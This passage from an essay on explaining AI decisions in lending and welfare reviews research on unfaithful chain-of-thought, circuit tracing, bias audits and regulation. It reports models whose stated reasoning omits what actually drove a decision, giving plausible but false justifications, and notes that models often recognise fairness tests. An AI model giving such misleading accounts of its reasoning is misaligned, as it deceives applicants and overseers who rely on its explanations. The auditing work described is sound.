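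The percentages also depend on the scoring method. Young used a second method that searched for keywords first and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models. This raised the overall figure from 69.7 to 82.6 percent, and the figure for the professor hint from 53.9 to 97.3 percent. The keyword search accepts any mention of the professor, whereas the judge counted only reasoning that depended on the professor's opinion. Young's result for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 percent, nearly double Anthropic's, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. A developer's claim of "90 percent faithful" reasoning therefore means very little unless the developer also describes the hints and the scoring.

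Another problem is that the applicant may see only the final answer. Using a rough keyword count, Young found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning passages but in only 28.6 percent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 percent and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 10,506 cases. The hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4 percent of cases, and in neither place in 11.8 percent. A bank that keeps the draft letter and discards the reasoning would lose most of the evidence. Some developers also show customers only a summary of the reasoning, so the bank may never have had the full text.

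Ordinary details in a loan application can influence a language model's decision without appearing in its explanation. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide on loans, job interviews and university admissions. Two of the loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and rejected the other. It justified the rejection by saying that the applicant's debts were too high for his income, and the approval by saying that his good credit outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed with the applicant's religion, its reasoning cited religion only 12.4 percent of the time.

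A refusal letter based on that reasoning would look sound. It would cite a specific factor from the file, and a loan officer who checked the arithmetic would find it correct. The officer could discover the problem only by seeing the other version of the application.

A model's reasoning is still worth keeping because it can reveal a fault, even though it can't rule one out. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast often guessed applicants' ethnicity from their names in its reasoning, though in the loan task it added that this was irrelevant. A bank should want to know about such guesses, whether or not it believes the disclaimer.

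### Tracing the calculation inside

Researchers can also skip the model's own account and study its internal calculation. Anthropic published a method for this in March 2025, called circuit tracing, and tried it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models. It works roughly like this:

1. Researchers train a substitute for part of the model. It reproduces the model's intermediate calculations using millions of "features", many of which become active for one recognisable idea, such as Texas or a rhyme.
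2. They run a prompt and record which features become active.
3. They calculate how strongly each active feature affected the others and the next word, and draw the result as a graph.
4. They remove the weak links, group similar features and label the groups, largely by reading the texts that activate them.
5. They suppress or replace a feature in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

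For a prompt requesting the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Replacing the Texas features with those for California changed the answer to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step, because the replacement would probably not have had this effect if the graph were wrong.

The method also showed that one of Claude's explanations of its own reasoning was false. To add 36 and 59, Claude used one path that estimated the sum and another that calculated the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. It had presumably learned that explanation from people's descriptions of addition.

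Circuit tracing is a mechanistic explanation of the kind that no law in the earlier cases requires, and its limits suggest why. Anthropic's researchers wrote that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, it captured only part of the calculation, and a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. Suppose a bank with 40,000 applications a year spent three hours on each:

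40,000 × 3 = 120,000 hours

That would take about 67 full-time employees. At the same success rate, they would learn something useful about 10,000 of the applications, but probably fewer in practice, because a loan file is far longer than those prompts. An investigator could sensibly use the method to trace a few suspicious decisions, but a bank couldn't use it to write its letters.

Benefit summaries pose another difficulty because each graph explains one word the model produced, while the most harmful error in a summary may be a fact it left out. If the summary never mentions that a claimant can't climb stairs, an investigator has no word to start tracing from. The original method also took as given which earlier words the model paid attention to at each step, so it couldn't explain why the model attended to some parts of a twelve-page file and not others, which is much of what an investigator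 would want to know.

Researchers have since tried narrower internal tests that need less labour. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) applies one to tasks including credit scoring. A steering vector is a pattern of a model's internal activity associated with a concept such as gender. The auditors removed explicit mentions of gender from the applicant's description, then strengthened or weakened the pattern and measured how the credit rating changed. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) combines internal analysis with 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differ only in whether the name is typical of Black or white Americans. As its title suggests, a model can make fair decisions in a test yet retain an internal association with race, which might affect its decisions in other circumstances.

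These tests suit a regulator better than a full graph does, because they answer a specific question about a whole system. But the auditor has to think of the concept first, and needs the model's weights, which a bank that rents a model over the internet doesn't have. Altering an internal pattern also shows only that the model could respond to gender, not that it does so when it reads ordinary files.

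### Changing one fact in the file

An auditor without access to the model's weights can still change one detail in a person's file and compare the model's decisions. Economists used this method long before language models existed, sending employers identical résumés under different names. With software, an auditor can repeat the test thousands of times.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five current models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency medical care. For each task, they gave each of 12 basic files 40 different names, chosen to suggest Black, white, Hispanic or Asian men and women. The models rated the files, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates.

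The two researchers planned 36 comparisons between groups. At the usual 5 percent threshold, nearly two would look significant by chance, so they corrected for this, and none remained significant. In hiring, the models shortlisted people with Black-sounding names 0.2 percentage points less often than people with white-sounding names, with a margin of error from 0.5 points less to 0.2 points more.

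Arcuschin and colleagues had reached a different result with similar changes to names:

| | Arcuschin and colleagues | Vohra and Ravikiran |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Seven, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Five, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 |
| Hiring files | 1,336 | 12, each under 40 names |
| Written reasoning before the answer | Yes | Switched off where possible |
| Effect of a Black-sounding name on selection | 2.7 to 5.1 points more often, in five models | No detectable difference |

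The newer models may be more even-handed, and the 12 files may also have missed situations in which a name matters. The lack of written reasoning is a less likely cause, since the gap in ratings shrank further when Vohra and Ravikiran switched reasoning on for two of the models. Whatever the cause, a bank can't assume that either result applies to the model it uses. It has to test that model with its own instructions and with files like those it handles.

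Both studies also contradict the common expectation that models penalise minorities. Every race or gender effect that Arcuschin and colleagues counted in their main results favoured women or minorities, whereas earlier audits had found effects in both directions. Such bias is still a concern for lenders, because US law also protects men and white applicants from discrimination.

These tests are easy to get wrong. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, ratings for Black-sounding names appeared to fall by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. They then noticed that the two groups had received different files in that part of the experiment, and when they compared identical files, the effect was 0.01 points. They also found that the candidate listed first in a ranking gained about a tenth of a place, an advantage at least comparable to any effect of race. An applicant who lost a job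 because of list order would have good reason to object, although no discrimination law covers it. Models often recognise such tests. When asked the purpose of a plain name-swap comparison, these five identified it as a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time.

Names are also a fairly weak signal. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone. In the loan experiment, Google's Gemma 3 27B approved applications 4.4 percentage points more often when they had a formal tone and 4.8 points more often when they showed good English. Benefit claimants describe their problems in their own words, so an audit that changes only their names could miss the larger effect of how they write.

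Summaries need a different measure because they contain no yes or no to compare. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) made male and female versions of 617 real descriptions of older people's needs from a London council, then had several models summarise both. Meta's open model Llama 3 showed no significant differences. Google's Gemma wrote more about men's physical and mental health and more often played down women's needs.

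Gemma's summaries of men were also more negative in tone. Councils allocate care according to need, so a bleak summary may get a man more help, while a woman with a cheerful summary may get less. A standard fairness check might have reported the difference in tone as bias against men. Both models are small and date from 2024, so the result provides little evidence about today's best models. The method would work just as well on those, and a welfare office could apply it to its own files before letting officers rely on the summaries.

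None of this explains an individual refusal. Suppose adding a sentence about religion to 2,500 loan files turns 220 refusals into approvals and 128 approvals into refusals:

(220 − 128) / 2,500 = 3.7 percent

The difference is nearly five standard errors, so the sentence clearly affects the results on average. But many of the 348 changes may be random, because the model might have given a different result if it had simply been run again on the same file. An applicant whose result changed can't tell whether religion was the reason.

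The bank could investigate her case by running her file through the model 200 times with the sentence and 200 times without it. If the model approved 90 of the first set and 70 of the second, the approval rates would be 45 and 35 percent, a gap of about two standard errors. That would be some evidence that religion affected her chances. The varying answers to the same file would also show that the bank's decision had depended partly on chance. Turning down the model's randomness makes its answers more repeatable, though Vohra and Ravikiran point out that even the lowest setting doesn't guarantee the same answer every time.

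### Use a simpler model

In a 2019 article, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that people should use models they can read for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Her main point is that a separate explanation can't match the original model perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the model. If an explanation agrees with the model for 90 percent of 40,000 applicants, it predicts the wrong decision for the other 4,000, and nobody can tell an applicant which group she is in. The objection applies to Shapley values and other post-hoc methods, and more strongly to a language model's explanation of its own output, which doesn't have to follow a fixed method.

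Rudin argues that for data in neat columns, such as income and missed payments, there is often little or no difference in accuracy between readable and opaque models after careful work. She was answering the usual objection that readable models are less accurate, so a lender that switches to one will refuse more people who would have repaid. She proposed that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions where a readable one performs equally well. This rightly puts the burden of comparing models on the developer, because only the developer can do it, and a developer that sells opaque models has little reason to look for a readable one.

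The argument for using models whose reasoning people can follow is strong for lending, where a bank can use a scorecard to decide from a few numbers. It doesn't work for summarizing a benefit claim, because no such model can process twelve pages of someone's medical history. The benefits office could instead divide the work. A language model would extract specific facts and quote the sentence that supports each one, and an officer would then decide from those facts or apply a published set of rules to them. A claimant could point to a wrong fact and have it corrected.

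The office would also have to check how often the model misses facts, by having people read a sample of claims in full. If they read 200 claims and found that the model had missed a decisive fact in 6, the error rate in the sample would be 3 percent, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 6 percent. In an office that handles 20,000 claims a year, that means roughly 200 to 1,300 people. The office wouldn't know why the model missed those facts, but it could judge whether the error rate was acceptable and compare it with that of officers who read the claims themselves.

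### Accept less explanation in return for safeguards

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), which the Bank for International Settlements published as the authors' own views, suggests that financial regulators could sometimes waive part of their explainability standards. They could do so only if the gap in explanation was limited and the model was "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. In return, a bank would have to test often whether the model's results were stable, monitor its output, strengthen human oversight and be ready to stop using it quickly. Regulators could also restrict the use of complex models in calculating how much capital a bank must hold, either by allowing them only for certain kinds of risk or by limiting how far they could lower the required amount.

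The argument resembles London's about medicines that work for unknown reasons. It is attractive in practice because existing guidelines require more explanation for riskier models and treat opacity as a source of risk, so the strictest requirements apply to the models that are hardest to explain. The paper also treats explanation as a matter of degree, which seems more realistic than classing models as either explainable or not.

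The safeguards protect a bank against losses better than they protect an applicant's rights. Repeated testing would reveal the lottery in the earlier example. But a 3.7-point difference between religions wouldn't trigger an automatic cut-off designed for extreme events, and a loan officer who reads a fluent draft with correct figures has little reason to overrule it. The bank would also need tests that change applicants' attributes, and the paper doesn't list these. Even with a waiver from a banking supervisor, the bank would still have to give refused borrowers reasons.

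The condition about performance may be hard to meet. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention in a footnote that a Canadian regulator and a research institute doubt whether complex models always predict better than simpler ones. The paper also concludes that language models may be limited to low-risk activities because banks don't know how developers trained them.

### Bar some decisions altogether

The strictest position is that, for certain decisions, an organisation shouldn't use a system it can't explain, however well the system performs. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates comes close to this in its standards, which require banks to treat a bought-in model as unfit for purpose if they don't fully understand it. The AI Now Institute recommended in 2017 that public agencies responsible for areas such as welfare and criminal justice stop using "black box" systems. The withdrawn American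 guidance on credit had a similar effect, since a lender couldn't use a model if it couldn't give accurate reasons for the resulting decisions.

The case for a ban is strongest when a public body refuses something that people can't get elsewhere. A borrower can try another bank, but a benefit claimant has only one welfare office, and she can't argue with a refusal if nobody knows what caused it. A model's good average performance doesn't help her show that it got her case wrong.

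The Emirati rule's "fully understand" test is too strict, though. In a British survey that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half of the financial firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. Taken literally, the rule would exclude every current language model, even for sorting post. People would fail the test too. Amsterdam, for example, never explained why its caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often. But an official can be questioned and made to justify a refusal from the file, so a narrower rule could require a person to give that justification before any refusal.

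Even that rule would depend on what the official reads. An official who has only the half-page summary can give honest reasons for refusing a claim without knowing that the claimant can't climb stairs, which is recorded on page nine.
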